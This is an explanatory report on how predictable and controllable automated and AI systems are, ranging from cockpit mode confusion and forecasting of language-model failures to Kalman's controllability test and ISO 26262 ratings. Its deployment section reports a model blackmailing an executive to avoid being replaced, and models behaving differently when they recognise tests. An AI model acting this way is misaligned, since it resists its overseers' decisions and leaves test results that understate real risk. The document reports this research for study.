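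This seems a sensible compromise, because a guarantee often requires reserving processor time that goes unused. If an engineer reserved 30 microseconds for the task that takes 3.4 on average, the processor would typically be idle for almost 90 per cent of the reserved time. That may be worthwhile for an airbag but not for a video call, where one late picture in a million does little harm. Timing is harder to guarantee in systems spread across a large network. Sifakis writes that most of their communication protocols have unpredictable timing, so they cannot support reliable control loops between machines.

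### Behaviour that follows a specification

If a system follows its specification, anyone who has read the specification can predict at least some of its behaviour. Engineers can sometimes use verification to prove in advance that the system follows its specification. One method, model checking, examines every state that a model of the system can reach. If a lift has five floors, doors that are open or closed, and a car that is moving or still, its model has 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. A program can check them all and confirm that the car never moves with its doors open.

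The number of states grows quickly, and adding 30 more yes-or-no variables to the model would give it over 20 billion. The proof also applies to the model, so it holds for the actual lift only as far as the model resembles it. Sifakis recommends verification for small systems where the cost is reasonable. He considers it misleading to hope that software engineering will become as predictable as civil or electrical engineering, which rely on theories of the physical world. He sees good reasons to believe that computing systems have no comparable theory.

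A specification also leaves many details open. If it requires the lift to answer every call within three minutes but doesn't set the order, the controller may choose at random which of two waiting passengers to serve first. Both passengers can rely on the lift arriving within three minutes, but neither can predict where it will go next.

### Automation surprises in aircraft cockpits

Airline pilots, by contrast, were often surprised by automation that followed its specification. A flight management system is a computer that steers the aircraft along a route the crew has entered. Together with the autopilot, it has many modes, or settings that change how it responds to commands. Some mode changes happen without a new command, such as when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude and the autopilot switches from climbing to level flight. Researchers call it *mode confusion* when the crew believes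 the automation is in one mode but it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected pilots' experiences of the flight management system in service and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later set up a team on the interface between crews and automation. The team wrote in its 1996 report that it had "frequently heard about automation 'surprises'" (quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*).

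In one well-known case, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots used the same knob to set the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another, so the digits 33 could mean either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 900 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at around 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. French investigators could not establish for certain why it descended so fast, but they thought the crew had most likely confused the two modes. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent with four digits.

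If the investigators were right, the autopilot did exactly what its specification required, and an engineer who knew the mode could have predicted the descent from the two digits. The crew had not distinguished between two states in which the autopilot responds differently to the same command. Training cannot help a pilot tell two such states apart if the display looks identical in both. The A320's display did label the mode, but the label was easy to overlook during a busy approach.

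*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises the question of whether such cases are small, independent glitches or evidence of deeper factors in how people design automation. Showing four digits removes one confusion, but it does not help a pilot with any of the other modes or with changes the automation makes without a command. The frequency of the reports the FAA team heard also suggests that more than a few bad displays needed fixing.

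The FAA's 2003 human factors design standard requires automated systems to "behave predictably", so that users know what the automation is for and how it will affect the operation. According to the standard, people who know how a system normally behaves can more easily recognise when it has stopped working. The standard also recommends effective feedback, because "silent" automation may surprise its users. The predictability rule sets no measurable level of predictability, although other rules in the standard require tests with representative users in realistic conditions.

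### Sammarco's attempt at measurement

Mining companies met a similar problem as computers replaced hard-wired controls, which failed in ways engineers knew well. Some mining machines in the United States and Australia moved unexpectedly and injured or killed people. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco looked for a way to identify unpredictable systems from their requirements, before anyone had written the software.

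He began with the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in many ways and have little slack between them. Critics objected that he gave no criteria for measuring either property. Sammarco addressed this by writing a system's requirements in a formal notation and drawing them as a graph, in which an arrow between two variables shows that one depends on the other. He then proposed 15 measures of the graph's complexity. Some counted the arrows into or out of a variable. Another, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths, which for a simple graph is

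arrows − variables + 2

Four variables in a chain have three arrows, so the complexity is 1. If seven arrows connect the same four variables, it is 5.

To test whether these measures were related to people's experience, Sammarco recruited 32 volunteers from a US government safety institute, most of them in technical jobs. They used a complex and a simpler version of one simulated system, which controlled the lights in an office. Each volunteer carried out three sets of tasks with both versions, half of them in a different order. After each set, they rated the system from 1 to 5 on predictability, usability and observability, which is how well the system keeps its user informed about its state. One of the predictability questions was how difficult it was to anticipate the system's output or behaviour. Sammarco combined the answers with observers' notes, which he weighted at 30 per cent. He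 excluded four volunteers who had given almost all top marks, because the observers' notes did not agree with those marks.

For the three sets of tasks, the median predictability scores were 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 for the complex version and 4.4, 4.7 and 5.0 for the simpler one. These gaps were about two points, whereas those for observability and usability were all below one point. Five of the 15 measures passed Sammarco's correlation threshold of 0.25. The cyclomatic complexity of the part of the graph around an individual critical variable had the highest correlation, 0.54, and the other four were between 0.27 and 0.32.

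The ratings are good evidence that people found the simpler version easier to anticipate. The evidence for the five measures is weaker. Sammarco tested how the measures related to a weighted combination of all three ratings, which does not show which measures are related to predictability specifically. Two versions and three sets of tasks also give at most six different graphs, which is too few to separate the effects of 15 measures, however many people take part. Sammarco acknowledged that the results might not apply to other systems or to less technical users.

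The study also measured how predictable the system seemed, but didn't ask participants to predict what it would do. An experimenter could have tested this by pausing the simulation, asking what the lights would do next and counting the correct answers. People can rate a system as predictable while being wrong about what it will do, as the crew at Strasbourg might have done with their autopilot until shortly before the crash.

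### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), instead divides predictability into technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is the extent to which a system performs a task as well as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions. The study is about military AI, but the distinction also applies to older automation.

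A drone that finds the exit of a building in 95 per cent of tests, and equally often in the field, would be technically predictable. Its operator may still be unable to say which way it will turn, because the building's layout is not known in advance. Operational predictability can therefore be low even when the drone is working properly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly uses "predictability problem" for the difficulty of anticipating what AI systems will do even when they function as designed.

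*Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, says that it was still unclear how to measure or enforce appropriate levels of predictability. According to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, Holland Michel recommended a common taxonomy and standard metrics. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a comment on a Red Cross conference, asks what "predictability" requires and argues that focusing on it is unlikely to prevent awful outcomes. A weapon can predictably hit the wrong target, but a commander who must decide beforehand whether an attack is lawful still needs some forecast of what the weapon will do.

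Holland Michel's two categories only partly cover the four properties that engineers call predictability. Determinism fits neither category, because a deterministic system may perform worse in the field than in tests when it receives new inputs, while a random one may perform just as it did in tests. Timing counts towards technical predictability only if the tests measured response times under a realistic load. Following a specification is closer to technical predictability, but a system that broke its specification in one test out of ten and keeps doing so at the same rate in the field is also technically predictable.

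Operational predictability is close to a person's ability to anticipate what a machine will do next but, like the ISO/IEC definition, it does not specify which person. A buyer who requires it therefore has to state who must be able to predict the machine's behavior, what that person will know at the time, and how far ahead they must be able to predict.

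## Predictability of machine learning systems

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes forecasting the *validity* of a system's output, meaning how correct, safe or otherwise good it is, instead of the output itself. The paper gives the example of a company that asks a language model to write a marketing speech. The company wants to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending people and help to sell the product, but it doesn't need to know the words in advance and would probably like some of them to be surprising.

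An engineer who could predict that a lift would go up could usually also tell whether it should. With a learned system, predicting the output can be easy while predicting whether it will be correct is hard, or the reverse. For example, the output of a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is completely predictable, but to predict which labels will be wrong, someone has to tell cats from other things, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

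### Unpredictability as the lowest achievable loss

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability relative to a forecaster. First choose a family of predictors, F, and a budget, b, which limits the data, computing time or other resources they may use. Then choose a rule, S, that scores each forecast against what happened, with lower scores for better forecasts. Unpredictability is the lowest average score that any predictor in the family can reach:

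Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂(V | H), v)]

Here H is the known history of the system, its users and their tasks, V is the validity of a later result, v is the observed value of V, and p̂ is the forecast. The scoring rule has to be *proper*, meaning forecasters get their best average score by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score, (q − v)² for a forecast q, is proper.

Suppose that two self-driving cars each complete 62.5 per cent of their journeys successfully. The first succeeds in clear weather and fails in fog, and 37.5 per cent of journeys are foggy. A predictor that can see the weather forecasts 1 on clear days and 0 on foggy ones, so its loss is 0. The second car succeeds at random, with the same probability on every journey. If that probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

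p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The best forecast is q = p, which leaves a loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, that more data or computing cannot reduce.

The first car's score depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knows only that it succeeds on 62.5 per cent of journeys also has a loss of 0.234. Now imagine a passenger who books a day ahead, using a weather forecast that predicts fog on 37.5 per cent of days. When it predicts fog, there is fog 80 per cent of the time, and when it predicts clear weather, there is still fog 12 per cent of the time. The passenger's best loss is

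0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.126

The same car is therefore perfectly predictable at departure and about half as predictable the day before. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't specify what the stakeholders know and when, whereas anyone applying this definition must specify both.

A system with a low Q can still be undesirable. A car that fails on every journey, for example, has a Q of 0. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats predictability and expected validity as two goals to balance. Q can also be low for a very reliable system even when nobody can tell which uses will fail. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a forecaster who always gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success has a loss of only 0.001. Dividing Q by p(1 − p), the loss of a forecaster who knows only the success rate p, corrects for this. The ratio is 0 for the first car at departure, 0.54 for the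 passenger who books ahead, and 1 for the car that succeeds at random or the forecaster who always gives 99.9 per cent.

### The validity envelope

A car that fails in fog can still be useful to someone who takes the bus on foggy days. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *validity envelope* for the conditions in which a predictor expects valid operation. More exactly, it is the largest part of the distribution of uses in which predicted validity averages at least ω and the predictor's loss is at most σ.

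With ω = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the first car's envelope is all journeys in clear weather. The second car has no envelope, because nothing a forecaster can observe separates its good journeys from its bad ones. If the buyer relaxed the thresholds to ω = 0.6 and σ = 0.25, every journey by the second car would fall within its envelope, so a claim that a system has a validity envelope is uninformative without the values of ω and σ.

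The envelope resembles the operational design domain of an automated car, which the developer declares in advance. But a predictor estimates the envelope from results and can use any input feature to draw its boundary.

In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a small external model to estimate the chance that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would correctly reformat each item in a set of untidy data. Rejecting every item with an estimated chance below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2 per cent across all items to 69.2 per cent among those GPT-3 still handled. This was a considerable gain from a very lenient rule, but about three in ten of the remaining answers were still wrong, and most users would want a much stricter rule.

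GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the external model (for the largest version of GPT-3, the Brier loss was 0.096 against 0.125), but the user has to run GPT-3 to obtain it. The external model lets the user reject an item without running GPT-3.

A more accurate system can be harder to predict. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs attempted navigation tasks in a simulated world, the entry Sparklemotion succeeded more often than Juohmaru but was much less predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice. This is right if the owner can assign the tasks Juohmaru is likely to fail to something else, but an owner without a fallback would still want the system that fails less.

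### People as forecasters

Most chatbot users have no external predictor, so they rely on their own sense of what the chatbot can do. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compares this sense with the errors of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. People judged the difficulty of questions that included additions, anagrams and science problems.

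Models did better on questions that people found easier, so human difficulty ratings helped predict model performance. However, even the newest models made mistakes on questions that people thought easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. Older models often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers accepted many of the wrong ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the errors follow a usable pattern, but that people do not use it well.

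These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the finding about avoidance has not held for all their successors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two later models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong, while the newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. Users of the newer model therefore get far more warning of failure, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly (22 per cent against 24). The comparison covers only one kind of question, and the company that published it made both models.

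### Estimating success from a task's demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt at an external predictor in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*. They wanted to predict a model's success on individual questions, including kinds of questions on which nobody had tested it. An average score helps little with this because it assigns the same probability of success to the easiest and hardest questions in a test, and it is even less informative about other tests.

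They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand that a question makes. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover the question's length and how unusual it is. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, each step up corresponds to a tenfold drop in the share of people who could answer the question. The language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with a consensus among five of the researchers.

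Next, the researchers ran 15 language models on all the questions and estimated 18 abilities for each model. An ability of 4 means that the model succeeds about half the time at demand level 4 if the other demands are no higher. These profiles explain, for example, why one DeepSeek model gets 90.5 per cent on a benchmark of school mathematics but 13.3 per cent on a set of hard olympiad problems, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical school problem demands levels 0 to 2, while the olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5.

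The researchers trained a separate predictor for each language model to estimate its probability of success on individual questions. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and its inputs were the 18 demands and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these predictors with two kinds that used the text of the question directly. One was a random forest given an average of numerical codes for the words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters.

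The following table gives each predictor's discrimination (how often it ranks a success above a failure) and calibration error (lower is better). The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks: discrimination | Familiar tasks: calibration error | New tasks: discrimination | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task demands | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
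| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model separated successes from failures as well as the demand-based predictor did, but its forecasts were less well calibrated. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the demand-based predictor took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the questions. On new tasks, the demand-based predictor had a modest advantage. When the researchers withheld entire benchmarks from training, its discrimination fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 0.04, but both competitors deteriorated much more.

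A discrimination of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks one pair in four the wrong way round. This is much better than guessing and could help a company decide which of several models should receive a request, but it would be a weak basis for leaving the outputs unchecked. Publicity for the study overstates the method's strength. Microsoft's page about the method, *ADeLe*, claims about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks. That figure matches the discrimination of 0.88 that the study found for GPT-4o on *familiar* tasks, and discrimination is not the percentage of forecasts that come true. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports a discrimination of 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks.

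The preprint's results for individual models also suggest that greater capability can make failures harder to foresee. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 71 per cent, but GPT-4o was more predictable in every comparison, on both familiar and new tasks. When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks, the predictor's discrimination fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length before answering and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. One proposed reason is that the collection contained few questions that the best models got wrong. If so, harder questions might restore the predictor's performance, but someone would have to keep adding them as models improve.

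The questions were also more clear-cut than ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with several valid answers, removed questions that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or wrongly marked, and dropped about 12 per cent of the remainder because two automatic graders did not clearly agree. These exclusions were reasonable in a test of the method, but much of everyday use involves vague requests and debatable answers. The study covers single text questions, not agents, whose success may also depend on what their tools return.

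### Why the same question can get different answers

All these predictors give each question a single probability of success, but a model may succeed at the same question on one attempt and fail on the next. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each fragment of text. Answers often differ between attempts even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable fragment.

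Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits may have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition affects the result, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions.

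*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that a language model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the load on the server varies. The server processes requests from several users in one batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same problem occurs on chips other than graphics processors. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finished at unpredictable times, but the paper argues that this is not the main cause, because the usual calculation seldom contains an operation whose result depends on which processor finishes first. Willison (2025),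 a software developer who quotes the paper's explanation, found the argument convincing.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which fragment is most probable. But if two fragments are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. He's team asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 fragments. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

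They fix this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The method requires replacing the routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (which relates each fragment to the earlier ones). It also slows the software, because the fixed order is not always the fastest. In He's test, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the best deterministic version.

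Repeatable answers help engineers find faults and researchers compare two versions of a model, but they help less with forecasting validity. Suppose rounding differences make a model answer a certain question correctly 70 per cent of the time. Removing those differences will make it always right or always wrong on that question. Someone who has already asked that exact question and checked the answer can then predict the result perfectly, but a first-time asker may know no more than before, and rewording the question can still change the answer.

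### Random and systematic errors

Whether a model repeats its mistakes or varies them affects what a forecaster can learn. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, divides a model's average error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which doesn't. It defines incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often as incoherent or more so. The researchers suggest that failures of very capable AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

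The evidence supports the claim about long tasks better than the prediction about future AI. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as both bias² and variance fall. If bias² drops from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, but total error falls to a quarter of what it was. The remaining errors would be harder to predict individually, because a mistake seen once may not recur. They would also be easier to reduce, because running the model several times and taking a majority vote removes random errors but not systematic ones.

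### Forecasting a model before training it

Training a large language model is extremely expensive, so developers try to forecast what they will get before they pay for it. They can do this quite well for the training objective itself. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, and it falls as a power of the computation, C, that developers spend on training:

loss ∝ C^(−α)

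Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described this relationship in 2020, along with similar ones for the amount of data and the size of the model. They estimated α at about 0.05 for computation, so using ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The company also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

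Customers buy models for their useful abilities, but forecasts of ability based on loss often fail. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) listed many tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

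Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, that a model gets each digit right with probability p, and that only a completely correct answer counts. If errors are independent, the success rate is p^10:

| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
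|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy per digit can improve steadily while its rate of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many apparent jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that a sudden jump in scores need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But an accountant needs the whole number to be right, and that success rate is still difficult to forecast, even for someone who knows how it depends on the accuracy per digit. If the forecast accuracy per digit is between 93 and 97 per cent and errors are independent, the success rate for a ten-digit number could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. The difficulty therefore comes mostly from a small forecasting error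 that the task magnifies, rather than from an unforeseeable change in the model.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that performance on tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some methods do not predict ability from loss, but extrapolate from the scores of existing models on many benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues note in the supplement to their *Nature* study that these methods can forecast a new model's average score on a benchmark they have already processed, if the model belongs to a family they have analysed. They do not forecast individual answers, so a developer may have a good idea of how a planned model will score overall but very little idea of which customers it will serve badly.

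### From tests to deployment

Forecasts based on tests can also fail because systems handle far more requests in use than in testing. A run of 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer could not rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict somewhat further than this. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a bad answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability can be informative even if it is one in a million. It is negligible for most requests but much higher for a few. The researchers found that the highest probability in a sample rises with the sample's size, regularly enough to extrapolate. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours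 that included helping with dangerous chemistry.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This may hold for a while after release, but the method does not account for users who discover a new kind of request, or for a model that behaves differently in tests than in use.

Conventional software has also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas language models seem to have learned to recognise tests through training. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model at telling them apart, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on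 a measure (AUC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for prediction only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model acting as a company's email agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, provided stronger evidence in a 2025 study of covert rule-breaking. They altered statements about being in a test in models' written reasoning, and found that awareness of a test reduced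 the misbehaviour.

Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and follows the rules in all of them, but breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the cases that it takes to be real. Testers will measure a violation rate of 1 per cent, while users experience a rate of 10 per cent. More tests would only make the developer more certain of the 1 per cent figure. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from deployment, which makes testing before release less dependable.

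Developers can make tests more realistic, or monitor a sample of real use. Monitoring avoids the difference between test and deployment, but it detects harmful behaviour only after it has begun.

### Whether predictability is part of reliability

Researchers disagree about whether predictability is a separate requirement. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one dimension of an agent's reliability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats it as a separate goal that developers may have to trade off against performance. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of companies that develop AI, classes it as a subset of transparency.

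The two self-driving cars are a test of the first view. They succeed equally often, so a reliability score based on failure rate is the same for both, but one has an unpredictability of 0 and the other of 0.234. Predictability also depends on the observer. It was different for the passenger who booked a day ahead, even though the car's failure rate was the same. Frequent failures and failures without warning also need different remedies, so a buyer needs a separate figure for each.

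Predictability can reasonably count towards reliability when agents are judged by how well they work in a company with staff who can take over. When researchers added a predictor to GPT-3 and refused the items it was likely to get wrong, the share of correct answers rose by 14 percentage points without any change to GPT-3. If the system includes the predictor and whoever handles the refused items, being able to foresee failures makes the whole system more reliable. For a requirement on the model alone, it is clearer to keep predictability and reliability separate.

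The case for placing predictability under transparency is weaker. Vakkuri and colleagues describe an autonomous coffee machine that succeeds eight times out of ten and leaves its owner wondering what went wrong the other two times. Seeing inside the machine might well explain the failures, but the owner might also notice that it fails whenever the water tank is nearly empty, and could then predict its failures without understanding the mechanism. The demand-based predictor similarly uses only the questions and a record of past results. Conversely, the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x) is completely transparent but soon becomes impossible to forecast from an imprecise starting value.

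## Controllability in control theory and under human supervision

A person who cannot predict a machine may still be able to correct it, just as a cyclist can't forecast the next gust of wind but steers against it when it arrives. In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable corrections exist, while in car safety standards and most writing about AI, the word means that people can correct the system in time. A machine can easily be controllable in the control-theory sense even though people can't correct it in time.

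### Kalman's definition and test

The state of a system is the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict its later behaviour from its inputs. For a simple lift, these might be the car's position and speed. Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, called a state controllable if some input can bring the system from that state to its resting state, zero, in finite time. The system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. Gilbert (1963) quotes another version of Kalman's definition, which requires that some control action can take the system from any state to any other in finite time. The two versions are equivalent for the systems below.

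A linear system with one input follows the equation

dx/dt = Ax + bu

Here x is the list of n state variables and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state variables change by themselves and affect one another, and the vector b describes how strongly the input acts on each. Kalman proved that the system is completely controllable if and only if the vectors

b, Ab, A²b, …, A^(n−1)b

are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Engineers usually put these vectors side by side in a matrix and check that its rank is n. Roughly, b is the direction in which the input pushes the state at first, and the other vectors are the directions in which that push then spreads.

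Suppose that a house has two rooms, whose temperatures are x₁ and x₂ degrees above the outdoor temperature. The first room has a unit that can heat or cool it by u degrees per hour. If the wall between the rooms lets no heat through, the equations might be

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₂

The input acts only on the first room, so b = (1, 0). Then Ab = (−1, 0) = −b, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. The system is therefore not completely controllable, and the unit cannot affect the second room.

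Now suppose that somebody opens a door, and heat flows between the rooms in proportion to the difference in temperature:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂

This time Ab = (−2, 1), which is not a multiple of b. The rank is 2, so the unit can control both temperatures, the second through its effect on the first.

Coupling the states doesn't always make a system controllable. If a duct delivers the same heat to both rooms, b = (1, 1) and Ab = (−1, −1), whether the door is open or shut. The owner can warm or cool the rooms together, but the difference between them shrinks at a rate that the unit cannot change. Kalman gave a similar example of two identical processes with one input. He warned that engineers who simplify the equations to describe only the combined output may not notice that they cannot control part of the system.

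### Observability

To choose the right setting, a controller needs to know the state. Kalman called a system completely observable if a finite record of its outputs is enough to determine all its state variables. Suppose that the only thermometer is in the second room. With an insulated wall, it gives no information about the first room. With the door open, the second equation can be rearranged as

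x₁ = dx₂/dt + 2x₂

so the controller can calculate the first room's temperature from the thermometer's reading and how fast it is changing.

Kalman showed that observability and controllability are duals, so the same test works for both once inputs and outputs are swapped. A thermometer that gives only the average of the two temperatures has the same weakness as the shared duct, because it cannot reveal the difference between the rooms. Gilbert writes that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available outputs.

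### What the test leaves out

A system that passes Kalman's test can reach a given state but may not be able to stay there. Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, and the owner wants the second room to end 10 degrees warmer and the first to end at the outdoor temperature. With the door open, the unit can do this by heating the first room and then cooling it. But when the rooms reach these temperatures, dx₂/dt = 0 − 20, so the second room starts to cool at 20 degrees per hour. To hold the second room steady, the unit has to keep the first room twice as far above the outdoor temperature as the second.

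The test also sets no limit on the time taken or the size of the inputs. Kalman proved that a completely controllable linear system can return to zero in an arbitrarily short time if the inputs can be as large as necessary. Warming the second room by 10 degrees within six minutes would require the first room to average over 100 degrees above the outdoor temperature.

Real inputs have limits, which matter most when a disturbance grows by itself. The system dx/dt = x + u, with u limited to values between −1 and 1, passes the controllability test because the input affects x. But if x has reached 2, it will keep growing even with the strongest opposing input. Similarly, a drone can tip too far for its motors to right it.

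Controllability also depends on how often the controller can act. Kalman found that some systems lose controllability when the input can change only at fixed intervals. For example, if a controller pushes a frictionless pendulum with constant force for exactly one complete small swing, the pendulum returns to its starting position and speed, however hard the controller pushes.

Finally, the test gives the same result whether a thermostat, the owner or an intruder controls the heating. It determines only whether suitable inputs exist, not whether anyone is awake, knows which input to use or has permission to use it.

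### Controllability ratings for cars

The car industry's definition does include people. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers electronic safety systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. These people may include passengers and pedestrians as well as the driver.

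Engineers assign each hazardous situation to one of four controllability classes. The 90 per cent threshold for C2 comes from an annex of examples and guidance; Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes it. The last column of the table gives the safety rating for a common and potentially fatal situation in each class.

| Class | Description | People usually able to avoid harm | Rating |
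|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | practically everyone | none |
| C1 | Simply controllable | at least 99% | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | at least 90% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | under 90% | D |

"Normally controllable" can therefore describe a malfunction that one driver in ten fails to handle.

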